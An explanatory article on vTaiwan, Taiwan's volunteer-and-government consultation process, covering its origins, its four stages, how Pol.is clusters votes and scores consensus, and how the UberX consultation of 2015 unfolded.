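# vTaiwan's four-stage process from proposal to legislation

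## What is vTaiwan, and how does an issue enter the process?

vTaiwan is a public consultation process in Taiwan, in which volunteers and government ministries work out rules together with the people whom those rules would affect. Most of the rules concern the digital economy. The volunteers belong to g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a community of programmers and activists that dates from 2012 and builds open-source tools for public use. Part of the discussion happens online, where the best-known tool is Pol.is, survey software that groups participants by how they vote on one another's statements. The rest happens in meetings, some of them livestreamed, with officials in the room. vTaiwan (2023) counts more than 28 issues since the start. The volunteers were still at work in December 2024, when they held a workshop on AI regulation in Taipei that *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*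 (2025) describes.

### Origins

In March and April 2014, President Ma Ying-jeou's government tried to rush a trade agreement with China through parliament. Protesters occupied the parliament building for about three weeks, in what became known as the Sunflower Movement. *CrowdLaw for Congress* (Noveck, Dinesh and colleagues, 2020) states that g0v led the protests. Liz Barry, who walked through the site that April, describes in *vTaiwan* (2016) a student-led occupation in which strangers argued over policy points in the street while technical crews broadcast them to the country. She gives g0v a smaller part, but adds that by the end the civic technologists had more public credibility than the government.

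The government had a programme and a call for cases before Jaclyn Tsai, the minister in charge, asked the volunteers for anything. Most accounts skip this step and go straight from the protests to a hackathon in December 2014. g0v's *vTaiwan 議題盤點* (2017), the volunteers' own working inventory of vTaiwan's issues, puts the first milestone in June 2014, when the government held the kickoff meeting of a "Virtual World Law Adjustment Program" under Tsai. Tsai, formerly IBM's general counsel for Greater China, was a minister without portfolio, a cabinet member who coordinates across ministries but doesn't head one. In July she asked every ministry to propose at least one internet-related case for public consultation. The programme's stated aim, on vTaiwan's *About Us* page, was to remove regulatory obstacles to online business. The Executive Yuan (the cabinet) approved the plan that December and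 picked ten themes for legal review, according to the official dataset entry *Virtual world development regulations adjustment planning scheme approved this* (2016).

Officials had trouble finding the people concerned. *From g0v to gov* (Tang, 2015), a set of slides, mentions a meeting about telework on 9 December 2014 for which they could not find anyone to represent teleworkers. (Audrey Tang was then a g0v programmer and later became Taiwan's digital minister.) Eleven days later, Tsai went to a g0v hackathon. Accounts differ on what she asked for. In Barry's account, she wanted a platform where the whole nation could discuss policy rationally. *開放政府觀察報告*, a review by 李 and 曾 of open government in Taiwan from 2014 to 2016, reports a much narrower question, which was whether Taiwanese start-ups could stop having to register in the Cayman Islands. After a day's work, the volunteers decided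 that it would be better to open the question to the public than to answer it themselves. The two accounts are compatible, since Tsai later recalled telling the hackathon about both the bills she was working on and the need for a platform to discuss them.

The site opened in February 2015 with two topics, closely held corporations and equity-based crowdfunding. Other sources give different dates. *vTaiwan* (Hsiao, Lin and colleagues, 2018), a paper by participants that many later descriptions rely on, gives 2014 as the launch year, which fits the hackathon but not the website. The Computational Democracy Project's *vTaiwan* page, by the makers of Pol.is, dates the "first test" to the Uber dispute in August 2015. That was the first case to use Pol.is, but Barry counts it as vTaiwan's twelfth topic.

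### The four stages, and how far to trust them

Noveck and colleagues give a detailed account of the process in its usual form, from which the following table draws.

| Stage | Purpose | Tools | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Choose an issue; find a ministry and a facilitator to take it on | Weekly meeting, shared notes on Hackpad, slides on SlideShare | An issue with a responsible ministry, a facilitator and a list of stakeholders |
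| Opinion | Collect facts, experiences and views | Questionnaires; Discourse, a forum where ministries answer questions; Pol.is | Two reports, one of raw data and one of interpretation |
| Reflection | Decide whether the issue is ready, then discuss it face to face | Consultation meeting of invited stakeholders and officials, with livestream and chat | Recording, transcript and summary notes |
| Legislation | Settle what the government will do | Talks between volunteers and ministry, using the reports and transcript | A draft bill, or a guideline, policy or statement, often with reasons for not legislating |

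The four-stage scheme is tidier and newer than the practice it describes. The phrase "proposal, opinion, reflection and legislation" appears in g0v's *vTaiwan project (info) page* (2018), which volunteers drafted that March, three years after the site opened. Their July 2017 inventory lists five "original" stages: opinion collection, discussion, suggestion, draft and final version. Barry describes four different phases: a Pol.is survey, a broadcast meeting where scholars and officials respond to it, a stakeholder meeting, and a final phase in which the government either acts on the points of consensus or explains why it cannot yet do so. Neither of these older schemes has a proposal stage, probably because ministries supplied the topics in the early days and nobody needed a procedure for choosing them. *Conversation Networks* (2025) instead starts the process at the weekly meetups, where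 participants identify issues before any survey goes out.

It is also unclear where the process ends. In an interview with Beth Noveck and Dane Gambrell on archive.tw (2020), Tang said that the original design ended well before legislation. By the consultation meeting, participants were meant to have agreed on a common question that everyone could live with. Developing the answers and getting them through parliament was "deliberately not part of the vTaiwan process", because the volunteers did not want to compete with elected representatives for legitimacy. This is hard to reconcile with the 2017 list, whose original stages include a draft and a final version.

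Issues also skipped or repeated stages. The FinTech sandbox, a law that lets financial technology firms run small experiments outside existing rules, never had a reflection stage because there was pressure to legislate immediately. An issue could return to opinion collection if it was not ready for a consultation meeting. Noveck and colleagues explain that no fixed rule governs the move from one stage to the next. Participants move on when they judge that they have "rough consensus", and the whole process has taken anywhere from three months to over a year. On an introductory slide, vTaiwan's volunteers list the steps as question, opinion, convergence, draft and law, followed by the word "repeat" and a note that this is the ideal.

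### Who ran it

Noveck and colleagues, following 李 and 曾, divide the work among three parties. A government agency sponsors the issue and submits whatever draft rules it has. Editors at the Science and Technology Law Institute, a government-sponsored legal research body, rework the material so that laypeople can discuss it. The g0v volunteers maintain the site and its content. The institute did more than edit. According to g0v's inventory, its main tasks on the platform were to report on foreign law and advise ministries on policy.

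Sources disagree about who was in charge of vTaiwan. The Computational Democracy Project says it is run by PDIS, the Public Digital Innovation Space, a team inside the cabinet. GovInsider's *How Taiwan is leading a digital democracy movement* says PDIS set up vTaiwan, but it also quotes Shu-Yang Lin of PDIS, who credits g0v's civic hackers with building it. The dates support Lin's account. The official biography on moda's *唐鳳 部長* page confirms that Tang led PDIS as a minister, and Tang became a minister only in October 2016, twenty months after the site opened.

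However, the government was already involved before then. A notice on the law adjustment programme's vTaiwan site reads "We established the 'vTaiwan Forum'" and gives ministries the lead in calling for opinions. A recollection on archive.tw describes vTaiwan as a joint effort of Tsai and the National Development Council, a government planning body. In the notes accompanying the site's source code, vTaiwan thanks g0v's contributors for building the site, and the council's Regulatory Reform Center and the law institute for their support. In an interview that Barry quotes, Tsai said the volunteers set and maintained the rules of discussion, while she made sure that ministries replied. In slides from June 2015, Tang called vTaiwan "volunteer-run", in contrast to Join, the government's own participation platform.

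The most defensible summary is that g0v built the site and ran the discussions, while Tsai's programme brought in the ministries and many of the topics. Some people worked on both sides, which probably explains some of the confusion. Tang did much of the early upkeep as a volunteer while also advising the government's programme. After Tang joined the cabinet in October 2016, Tsai chaired vTaiwan as a private citizen. A change of government five months earlier had removed the process's old backers from the cabinet. Tang credits members of parliament with keeping it going during those months by questioning the premier about it.

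By January 2020, Tang was attending about one meeting in ten and told Noveck and Gambrell, "It's not like I run the show." Tang described a minister's job as getting the right officials to turn up. By then the government ran a separate network of participation officers, civil servants who handle public engagement in each ministry. The network had borrowed vTaiwan's methods and worked through 60 cases. The Computational Democracy Project describes specially trained staff whose participation is mandatory, which fits the officers' network better than it fits vTaiwan.

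vTaiwan's funding is less clear. Noveck and colleagues call the process government-funded, and so does Participedia's *vTaiwan* (2021), though it found no budget. But in the chat archive of g0v (2024), an organiser announces that about 640,000 (presumably New Taiwan dollars) remained from a project with OpenAI. The organiser says this was the first money the vTaiwan community had ever had of its own, and the community had no procedure for spending it.

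### The proposal stage

An issue normally starts at the weekly meeting, which the volunteers call a mini-hackathon and hold on Wednesday evenings. Anyone may attend, and programmers, civil servants, journalists, scholars, lawyers and students have all come. 李 and 曾 stress that the meeting took place outside government offices and had neither a chair nor a set agenda. Tang compared it to a dinner party whose only procedural requirement is to record who came, what they did and why. For example, a notice of 4 July 2018 in the archive of g0v (2018) gave the location as a room at the Social Innovation Lab, booked for two hours from half past seven. It listed a few subjects and included an invitation for everyone to add more to the shared notes. By March 2024 the meeting had moved online.

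One subject on that July list, a comparison of competing bills on the sharing of intimate images without consent, came from the volunteers. They had agreed that it was urgent and ran a Pol.is survey on it from 7 June to 21 July 2017. Many early topics came instead from Tsai's request to the ministries.

Either way, an issue had to meet four requirements, according to Tang's slides of June 2015. The main stakeholders had to be internet users, the issue had to bear directly on laws or regulations, the first discussion had to stay open for at least 30 days, and the proposer could not have already settled on a solution. The last requirement is hard to reconcile with ministries' practice of submitting draft rules, and it is not clear how strictly anyone applied it. The limit on subject matter did have some effect. g0v's inventory includes a reform of the law on lawyers, which a judicial reform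 group had proposed and hosted on its own site. The volunteers apparently left it off vTaiwan because it had no direct connection with technology law.

Once the volunteers have an issue, they look for stakeholders, meaning anyone who is affected by it or knows something about it. The officials at the telework meeting had been unable to do this. Barry traces the vTaiwan approach partly to RegulationRoom, a Cornell University project with a method for discovering stakeholders. Participedia reports that organisers use ministries' contacts, g0v's own circle, a mailing list and paid advertising, and ask the people they reach to suggest others. Searching through networks finds people with a direct interest fairly quickly, but is much less likely to find people whom nobody in the network knows. Participedia suggests that these may include poorer and less educated people.

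Participants record what they learn in shared notes that anyone can read and edit, at first on Hackpad and later on a similar tool, HackMD. These notes matter more than minutes do in most organisations because the participants keep changing. Tang said that none of the people who sketched the original process on a whiteboard in 2014 were still regulars by 2020, and that newcomers could pick up the work from the notes.

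The issue must meet two conditions to go further. The first is that a facilitator adopts it and guides it through every later stage. Facilitators use the Focused Conversation Method, which takes a group through four kinds of question in a fixed order: what the facts are, how people feel about them, how they interpret them, and what they want to decide. This order keeps the group from arguing about decisions before it has a common set of facts.

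The second condition is that the competent authority, the ministry or agency legally responsible for the subject, accepts the issue and becomes accountable for it. Noveck and colleagues state that the authority may refuse, and that the process does not start without its agreement. This requirement makes practical sense because, without a responsible ministry, nobody would answer questions on the forum or be able to act on the result.

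But it also means that a ministry can keep an issue out by declining it. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Trailblazers of digital participation* lists this among vTaiwan's limitations, as a sign of weak institutional footing, and Participedia reports doubts about how independent the process can be on such terms. Participedia's evidence is indirect. It cites the limited use that President Tsai Ing-wen's government made of vTaiwan and the government's withdrawal of a bill that had come out of the process, neither of which is a refusal at the proposal stage. Such refusals would leave little trace in a list of completed cases, so any success rate based on that list covers only issues that a ministry was willing to hear.

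A ministry's freedom to refuse depended a good deal on who was asking. Tsai's request of July 2014 came from inside the cabinet, and Tang thought the process would keep working as long as some minister with responsibilities across ministries was willing to call officials in. The subject also mattered. In Tang's view, vTaiwan works best where the government knows almost nothing about possible solutions. A ministry in that position has something to gain by accepting a request, so it has much more reason to accept than one that has already made up its mind.

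## How were opinions collected and grouped?

Once an issue had a ministry and a facilitator, the volunteers explained it to outsiders, looked for more of the people it affected, and collected opinions in a form that officials could use. Noveck and colleagues describe a fairly regular order of steps, though the volunteers did not use every tool on every issue.

### Papers, questionnaires and the forum

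The volunteers began by publishing a description of the issue, along with any research or presentations they had. They put difficult terms in a dictionary that anyone could edit, to prevent pointless fights over definitions. Barry credits this idea to RegulationRoom as well.

The volunteers continued to search for stakeholders using what they called "rolling questionnaires". They asked known stakeholders, and then a wider circle, what they knew about the issue, what experience they had of it, and whom else to ask. Respondents could remain anonymous, keep their answers within the vTaiwan community, offer to do a longer interview, or sign up for news about the issue.

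Participants asked the government questions on the Discourse forum, where each ministry had its own account. They could tag a ministry, which then had seven days to reply, and ministries could tag one another. In the site's user manual, g0v asked people to give reasons for their suggestions, with sources if possible, and to press "Like" instead of repeating someone else's point.

The forum worked less well for large groups. According to Barry, three volunteers moderated it full-time, but it reached only tens of people on average. Chia-Liang Kao, a co-founder of g0v, had seen Pol.is (now usually spelled Polis) break a deadlock among organisers of open-source conferences. vTaiwan adopted it in July 2015 for its survey on UberX, Uber's service using private cars.

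In an interview with the researcher Yu-shan Tseng (Tseng and Tang, 2018), Tang said that the volunteers kept using forums and questionnaires for subjects on which few people had strong feelings. They used Pol.is when attention in the press and on social media led them to expect more opinions than anyone could read. The cases with Pol.is results are therefore the more heated ones and don't represent vTaiwan's work as a whole.

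Noveck and colleagues report that each round of opinion collection lasted at least a month, with no limit on the number of rounds. The UberX survey ran for about that long, four weeks according to g0v.

Sources disagree on how vTaiwan used Slido, a tool for collecting and ranking an audience's questions. In its inventory of July 2017, g0v dates the first use to August 2016, for "stakeholder discovery" on the FinTech sandbox and on a revision of company law. The summary by Noveck and colleagues lists Slido as a tool for sharing documents. This is probably a slip, because their full case study says the volunteers shared documents on SlideShare, a document-sharing tool with a similar name. The inventory is also closer to the events, and the people who ran the process wrote it. It also gives "stakeholder discovery" as the purpose of the first use of Pol.is. Apparently the volunteers wanted both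 tools to show them who cared about an issue as well as what those people thought.

### Writing and voting on statements

A Pol.is participant sees one short statement at a time and votes agree, disagree or pass. Participants can also write statements for others to vote on, but there is no reply button. In *Motivation*, Polis' developers explain that they dropped threads and direct replies so that people could join at any time without having to untangle the earlier discussion. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) add in *Polis*, the developers' paper on their method, that the lack of replies makes it harder for one person to take a conversation off topic.

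Participants answered each other anyway. In *Sorting a Public*, Moats and Tseng went through the UberX data day by day and found waves of statements that read like replies. For example, after several people had praised Uber's low prices, someone wrote that its pricing was opaque.

The first participants need something to vote on, so the organisers write opening statements. Tang's usual set had nine. Three were about the participant ("I have used Uber"), three took a position (such as that insurance matters), and three expressed a wish about what the government should do. To get the positions and wishes, the volunteers asked each stakeholder for the one thing they most wanted to include, and they also used lobbyists' demands. They did not follow this pattern strictly. Moats and Tseng list ten opening statements for UberX, three on identity and seven on matters such as tax and peak-time prices.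 Tang recalled that only the one about accident insurance made the final list of consensus statements. Participants wrote the rest, and their ability to add statements is the main advantage of Pol.is over an ordinary questionnaire.

Barry writes that with Pol.is the volunteer moderators "were no longer needed" at this stage, but Tang recalled approving every new statement in the UberX survey before it appeared and watching the queue almost constantly. For a later survey on Airbnb, Tang let statements appear by default. Their number grew rapidly, the quality was poor, and Tang had to prune them quickly. Until 2018 the software allowed only one moderator per conversation.

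Tang described moderation as mostly removing duplicates. Moats and Tseng found that the UberX moderator also reworded statements that were unclear or too long. When a participant wrote that Uber was an IT business, the moderator added a statement that it belonged to the service industry. Small and colleagues report that 98 of nearly 200 statements were left after moderation. Pol.is saved labour because nobody had to work out which camp each opinion belonged to, but one person still decided which opinions were different enough to keep.

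### From votes to a map

Pol.is keeps the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agree vote is 1, a disagree vote is −1 and a pass is 0. Many cells are empty because most people stop before seeing every statement. Small and colleagues explain that the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement and leaves out anyone who has voted fewer than seven times, a cut-off they call "somewhat arbitrary".

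With 100 statements, each participant is a point in a space of 100 dimensions, too many to plot. Principal component analysis reduces these to two. It finds the direction along which participants differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining difference. It plots everyone on those two axes, so people who vote alike end up close together.

Filling the gaps with averages pulls people who voted on few statements towards the centre. To correct for this, Pol.is multiplies each person's distance from the centre by √(*C*/*C*ₚ), where *C* is the number of statements and *C*ₚ is the number that the person voted on. This doubles the distance for someone who voted on a quarter of the statements.

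The map shows only part of the variation in votes. In the UberX survey, the first axis captured 22% and the second 6.2%, so the map left out more than 70%.

The software then sorts the participants on the map into groups with a standard method called k-means. It places a chosen number of centres, assigns each participant to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its participants, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Pol.is does this for two, three, four and five groups and keeps the number with the best silhouette score, which measures how much closer people are to their own group than to the nearest other group. The display changes only after a new number has scored best four times in a row, so that groups don't keep appearing and vanishing.

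Tang told Tseng that there could be one to five groups, which seems to be a mistake. Small and colleagues give a minimum of two, as does Gelauff's *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations that draws on the source code. A silhouette score also requires a second group for comparison. The procedure therefore always divides participants into at least two groups, however much they agree.

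In the UberX survey, Moats and Tseng found four groups on the first day, three on the second and two from the third day on. They argue that the final split into pro-Uber and anti-Uber camps hid a spectrum of views. Many people in the "anti" group liked Uber's price and service, and many in the "pro" group wanted insurance and compliance with local rules. Their network diagrams use only agree votes, which they concede could make the division look milder than it was, but the developers' plot of the same data also shows one continuous cloud with two ends.

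### Scoring agreement across groups

The groups matter because Pol.is uses them to decide what counts as common ground. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* sets out the calculation. For each group, the software estimates the chance that a member agrees with the statement:

(agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

It then multiplies the estimates for all the groups. Because of the added 1 and 2, the estimate starts at one half for a statement with no votes, and a few early votes cannot push it to an extreme.

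Suppose that group A has 100 voters, group B has 40, and everyone votes on two statements.

| | Group A | Group B | Overall approval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 80 agree: 81/102 = 0.79 | 30 agree: 31/42 = 0.74 | 110 of 140 (79%) | 0.59 |
| Statement Y | 100 agree: 101/102 = 0.99 | 5 agree: 6/42 = 0.14 | 105 of 140 (75%) | 0.14 |

An ordinary poll would give the two statements almost the same score. Here X scores about four times as high as Y because hardly anyone in group B agrees with Y. The 40 people in B count as much as the 100 in A, so a larger group cannot decide the result by size alone.

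Pol.is also picks out statements that are typical of one group, partly by dividing the rate of agreement inside the group by the rate outside it. For group A, this ratio is about 7 for Y (0.99/0.14) but only 1.1 for X, so Y would still be a good candidate for the list of statements that set group A apart.

Tang described a stricter formula to Tseng, in which only support above 50% counts. The software would subtract 0.5 from each group's rate, treat anything negative as zero, double the result, and multiply the groups' results together. On the raw percentages, X would score 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and Y would score zero. This version does not appear in the developers' paper or documentation, and it is unclear whether vTaiwan's early cases used it.

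Under the published formula, scores from different conversations are not comparable. A statement with 80% support in every group scores 0.64 if there are two groups, but only 0.33 if there are five. The Computational Democracy Project warns that the measure "can vary significantly" depending on how the groups are drawn.

### Which statements people saw

In vTaiwan's early cases, every statement on Pol.is had the same chance of coming up next. Gelauff found that this was so until January 2018, and Small and colleagues confirm that statements were not weighted at the time of the UberX survey. In the interview dated February 2018, Tang still spoke of weighting as a change under discussion. Noveck and colleagues' description fits later versions, in which Pol.is gives each statement a priority score that affects how soon people see it. According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Comment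 Routing*, the software favours statements that are new, that help to place people on the map, or that seem likely to foster consensus.

Most of vTaiwan's cases came before that change. g0v counted 26 cases by the end of February 2018, and vTaiwan's own count in 2023 was only slightly higher.

Gelauff calculates that the later software gives a statement everybody agreed with 121 times the priority of one everybody disagreed with, if each has ten votes and they are otherwise alike. Popular statements therefore get more exposure. vTaiwan's early surveys did not favor popular statements in this way. Each statement had an equal chance of being shown next, but the numbers of votes were still unequal. A statement from the first day had weeks to collect votes, and people who voted early and never came back missed everything written later.

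### The two reports

When a round closed, the volunteers published their two reports, one with the "raw" numbers and one with a "second-hand" interpretation, and sent them to the competent authority. Both reports then served as material for the next weekly meeting and the consultation meeting.

Pol.is could not produce its own reports until around the time of the 2017 survey on intimate images. Before that, facilitators worked from the exported votes. They listed the statements that all groups agreed on, then the ones that distinguished each group. Tang called this work tedious and uncreative, but it did involve some choice. Tang normally left out statements that most people had rejected, but in the UberX survey kept one saying that the government should simply fine Uber and skip the discussion. Showing that most participants disagreed with it helped to justify holding the meeting. Tang admitted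 that this was "somewhat arbitrary". Tang also put the votes from every survey online, so anyone could check the interpretation.

### Reading consensus off a map

Gelauff's study covers Polis conversations from many countries, each with at least 100 voters. It gives an idea of what results usually look like, which helps in judging whether any one result is unusual. Its country table does not list Taiwan by name, so the study is evidence about the software more than about vTaiwan.

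Of the 114 conversations with a reported number of groups, 85 (about three quarters) had two. Two is the fewest the software can produce, so a map with two groups is weak evidence that the public is divided into two camps. Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes in 112 conversations and got the same number in only 70, more in 33 and fewer in 9. The numbers differ because Pol.is starts each update from the previous one, so the result depends partly on the order of the votes. Gelauff does not claim that the recalculated numbers are better. But if the number of groups is this sensitive to the method, so are the consensus scores, which depend on the groups.

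About 82% of statements with at least ten votes from people other than the author drew more agreement than disagreement, so a majority in favour is not much of a finding by itself. The 97% and 96% support that Tang reported for the top UberX statements is much more impressive, as is high support within each group.

The organisers' choices also affect the results. They wrote a median of 23 opening statements, more than twice Tang's nine. Of the opening statements, 70% won a majority, compared with 84% of those written by participants. Organisers may deliberately include contentious positions, as Tang did with the lobbyists' demands, or participants may prefer to write things that others will like, but Gelauff could not tell which.

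vTaiwan had a further habit that makes consensus more likely to turn up. Tang considered a survey successful if more than about three statements scored well across all groups, and was willing to run it for another week if they did not. If organisers stop when they find agreement and carry on when they don't, their finished surveys will show more agreement than surveys with a fixed end date. How often vTaiwan extended a survey for this reason is not clear.

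The participants were also not a random sample. Two days before the Airbnb survey closed, the company emailed its members in Taiwan and asked them to take part, which brought in many new voters. The scoring partly protects against this, because extra votes from one group cannot give a statement a high score if another group rejects it. It does not help if the new voters change how participants are divided into groups. Tang recalled that the developers had found participants in the UberX survey evenly spread across Taiwan, but the survey did not ask about age or gender, so nobody could check those.

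Participants may also see the map while they are still voting. The developers intended this. Small and colleagues hoped that showing people their common ground would help move deadlocked issues. The Computational Democracy Project accepts in *Criticisms of the Methodology* that it is reasonable to ask whether Polis is for surveying opinion or for building consensus. Moats and Tseng worry that displaying two camps may instead harden them. In the UberX data, the split into two groups came slightly before the statements turned into simple arguments for and against Uber, but they stress that this does not prove that one caused the other.

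The wording of a consensus statement matters as much as its score. In the UberX survey, both groups agreed that fair regulation was important but disagreed on whether Uber was already regulated enough. Small and colleagues see finding this common ground as a strength of open-ended statements, since a fixed questionnaire could easily have missed it. For a ministry writing a rule, however, whether Uber is regulated enough is the harder question, and the map shows only that people disagree about it.

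## How did grouped opinions become a draft rule, and who wrote it?

The reflection stage began once the two reports were out, when the volunteers and the responsible ministry decided whether the issue was ready for a face-to-face meeting. If they thought it was not, they opened another round of opinion collection.

### The consultation meeting

According to Noveck and colleagues, the organisers chose a facilitator for the meeting, drew up an agenda and a guest list, and agreed with the ministry on how much of the issue to cover. The facilitator and the officials held a pre-meeting at least a week beforehand. The ministry therefore had a say over the scope of the discussion before the stakeholders met.

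Only invited people could attend in person, including scholars, officials, company representatives and the people who had been most active online. Everyone else could watch a livestream and write in its chat, and the facilitator picked out contributions that seemed "insightful and valuable". The facilitator began by summarising the process so far, and then the stakeholder groups gave presentations. Throughout, the facilitator typed a summary that was projected for the room, so speakers could see at once how their points had been understood. The volunteers kept a transcript and put the video on Facebook, where people could keep commenting for weeks.

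The facilitator led the discussion with the Focused Conversation Method, which has four steps covering facts, feelings, interpretations and decisions. Noveck and colleagues illustrate them with vTaiwan. It is a fact that vTaiwan is a project, the opinion that it is great is a feeling, the view that it should expand is an interpretation, and an agreement to expand it within a month is a decision. A Pol.is survey could collect many of the feelings in advance. In the introduction to the Uber survey, *UberX 自用車載客*, the organisers asked people to begin each statement with "I feel".

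### Who wrote the drafts

After the meeting, the volunteers and the ministry reviewed both reports, the transcript and the rough consensus, which the ministry was responsible for acting on. The result was either a draft bill for parliament or a guideline, policy or statement, often with a point-by-point explanation of why the ministry would not legislate.

The public rarely wrote the draft rules. In its July 2017 inventory, g0v notes that when ministries proposed an issue, they mostly supplied the draft themselves. Sometimes they commissioned an expert, such as the constitutional court justice 謝在全, who wrote a draft law on using business assets as security for loans. Ministries also turned to the Science and Technology Law Institute, which wrote a clause on order confirmation for online shopping contracts and several amendments to company law.

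The volunteers called all this "co-create", because officials, scholars and members of the public could contribute at any point. But in every case up to then, the government had written the final draft that went to parliament. No vTaiwan rule required this, but nobody outside government had yet drafted a bill directly. The closest to an exception was the national open data licence of November 2015, which was not a bill but which officials wrote together with civil society.

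The inventory includes one example of a rule that a ministry took from online suggestions, the threshold for the amount raised through crowdfunding. Equity crowdfunding, in which a company sells small stakes to many people online, was one of vTaiwan's first two topics. The Financial Supervisory Commission, the industry's regulator, approved the regulation in April 2015.

The other opening topic, closely held companies, which have few shareholders and whose shares the public cannot buy, led to vTaiwan's first statute. 唐 gives the dates in slides from June 2015. Discussion began on 1 February, the consultation meeting followed on 12 March, and a working group formed on 17 March. The draft went to parliament on 1 May, and a committee approved it with cross-party support on 1 June. According to g0v, the draft became law the same month.

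The working group met on a livestream to "co-create" drafts, but g0v credits the text to the law institute and 邵慶平, a professor. Online participants did not write the rule in either case. They changed a number in the crowdfunding regulation, and in the company law case they discussed a text that specialists had written. Few people were in a position to write or influence a rule; in the same slides, Tang counted 250 participants and 45 working-group members for the whole site.

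### The UberX survey

In a talk, Tang said that for Uber "the vTaiwan existing process doesn't work". Its legitimacy had depended on all the domestic stakeholders attending a working group and agreeing, so that nobody in the media or parliament could deny the consensus. Tang probably meant the working-group method, not the UberX consultation as a whole, since vTaiwan adopted Pol.is for that case.

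The transport ministry already had a position on Uber. According to a July 2018 investigation report by the Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog, the ministry began fining Uber in September 2014 and gave the company's representatives three conditions in January 2015: the ministry would not exempt Uber from the rules on private and commercial vehicles, it would regulate Uber, and Uber had to pay tax on its income from Taiwan.

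The survey asked whether UberX needed to follow the same laws as taxis and rental cars. Moats and Tseng point out that a yes-or-no question may already encourage two camps. The organisers could have asked how the government should regulate Uber, if at all. They did tell participants that the aim was to find different groups and common ground, not to count how many people held each view. They would then ask the ministry to respond and decide whether to start a further stage.

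The highest reported turnout is almost five times the lowest. Moats and Tseng used voting data that a data scientist at Pol.is helped them obtain. The other figures come from Noveck and colleagues, Bertelsmann Stiftung and Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber*.

| Figure | Source | What it is supposed to count | Comparison with the voting data |
|---|---|---|---|
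| 1,737 people, 47,539 votes, 196 statements | Moats and Tseng | The survey | The fullest count |
| 925 people, 31,115 votes, 145 statements | Noveck and colleagues | The survey | Probably an earlier or partial count |
| 1,875 people | Noveck and colleagues; Shareable | Attendance at the August meeting, mostly online | A different event |
| 3,000 people | Shareable | Survey participants | Too high |
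| More than 4,000 people | Noveck and colleagues | People who helped set the meeting's agenda | Too high for voters |
| More than 4,500 people | Bertelsmann Stiftung | People who took part on Pol.is | Too high for voters |

The figure of 31,115 votes is probably the total when the survey officially closed, because it fits the "more than 30,000" interactions that Uber counted in data vTaiwan released on 15 August 2015. The seven-vote minimum for the opinion groups cannot fully explain the difference. The 812 missing people would have cast at most six votes each, or 4,872 in total, but 16,424 votes are missing. Voting may have continued after the official close, since the survey's introduction still invited new statements at a time when it also linked to the record of a consultation meeting. However, Moats and Tseng describe their data as covering only the month of the survey, so it is unclear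 whether later votes account for the rest.

The 1,875 viewers did not all watch at once. In the transcript, archive.tw's *UberX consultation* (2015), the facilitator mentions almost a hundred people online at the start and nearly 200 at the end. The 1,875 may include people who came and went or who watched the recording. Shareable's 3,000 could be a rounded sum of 925 voters and 1,875 viewers, and the figures above 4,000 may include people who read the statements without voting. These explanations are guesses, but none of the three larger figures can be a count of voters.

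### Where the common statements came from

Uber's analysis gives the overall support for individual statements:

- 92% of 555 voters agreed that UberX cars should carry passenger liability insurance.
- 86% of 429 voters wanted fair rules for the transport industry that did not protect particular vested interests.
- 95% of 233 voters thought the government should use Uber's challenge to improve the supervision and rating of taxis, so that taxi drivers and passengers could have the same quality of service.

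The last of these is the best known, but it had fewer than half as many voters as the insurance statement. People were also divided on the question that mattered most to Uber, which was whether its existing protections for passengers were good enough for it to operate. Among people who had used Uber, 81% thought they were, compared with 34% of people who had not.

According to a popular account of the survey, the two sides moderated their statements to win each other over. Nishio's *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?* reproduces Tang's 2016 version. The group opposed to Uber began by demanding that Taipei cancel the company's registration, which 75% of the group supported. A week later, it had "toned down" to a statement that the ministry should actively outlaw unlicensed passenger vehicles, with 87% support. MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan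 uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018) similarly reports that members of both camps started posting about things everyone could accept, such as safety and insurance.

The timestamps that Moats and Tseng publish do not fit this account well. The moderator entered the statement about unlicensed vehicles on 30 June, as one of the opening statements, and the demand to cancel Uber's registration came later, on 16 July. The group's most typical statement may have become milder, but nobody wrote the milder one as a compromise. The moderator also entered an insurance statement on 30 June, and another followed on 2 July, about two weeks before official voting began. The statement about improving taxis is a better example, because a participant, Irvin Chen, wrote it during the survey. In Nishio's extracts, it has 95% support across all groups.

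The camps' relative sizes also changed. After a few days, the anti-Uber group was about twice as large as the pro-Uber group, according to MIT Technology Review. Moats and Tseng also found more people on the side of regulation on the third day, but by the end the pro-Uber group was larger. It was 54% to 56% in Nishio's extracts.

Moderation affected which arguments people could vote on. On the second day, participants wrote several long statements attacking the ministry for letting an illegal business continue, including one about who would be responsible after an accident. The moderator deleted four of them, possibly for their length. Moats and Tseng think the moderator probably wrote the short statement that replaced them, which called on the government to suspend Uber's business and added that citizens did not need to give their opinions. It received more disagree votes than any other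 statement. But it broke the rule of one opinion per statement, so someone who wanted Uber suspended but also valued the consultation had no clear way to vote on it.

Moats and Tseng also question what a vote meant. Participants could agree with a statement because they thought it was true, or merely because they thought it was relevant. Some were trying to change the subject of the debate, for instance from Uber's legality to the long-standing oversupply of taxis, and a map of votes for and against does not capture this well. Moats and Tseng suggest, among other things, that the software always look for at least three groups and take account of how statements are worded.

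### The meeting of 27 August 2015

About thirty people introduced themselves at the meeting, none as an Uber driver, according to the transcript. They came from the transport, finance and economic ministries, Uber, the company Taiwan Taxi, a taxi trade association, universities, a youth advisory council and vTaiwan's online community.

Tang presented the survey results, including six "joint recommendations", and acknowledged that some contradicted each other. (MIT Technology Review reports seven consensus statements.) The ministry and Uber each spoke for 15 minutes. Taiwan Taxi and the trade association spoke next, and then anyone could speak.

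The ministry's representative argued that Uber was a taxi business because it set prices, trained drivers and dispatched them to passengers. It was not carpooling, because the drivers had no reason of their own to make the trip. Taiwan's cities also had too many taxis, and their drivers earned little. The representative invited Uber to join the existing taxi system but did not promise to adopt the survey's recommendations.

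Uber instead concluded from the same survey that both groups wanted new rules for a new kind of service. Its lawyer asked whether Taiwan really needed another taxi company. Tang suggested that the main obstacle for Uber was the rules on vehicles, not professional licences and police checks, and the lawyer signalled agreement. This narrowed the dispute, which was roughly the purpose of the meeting.

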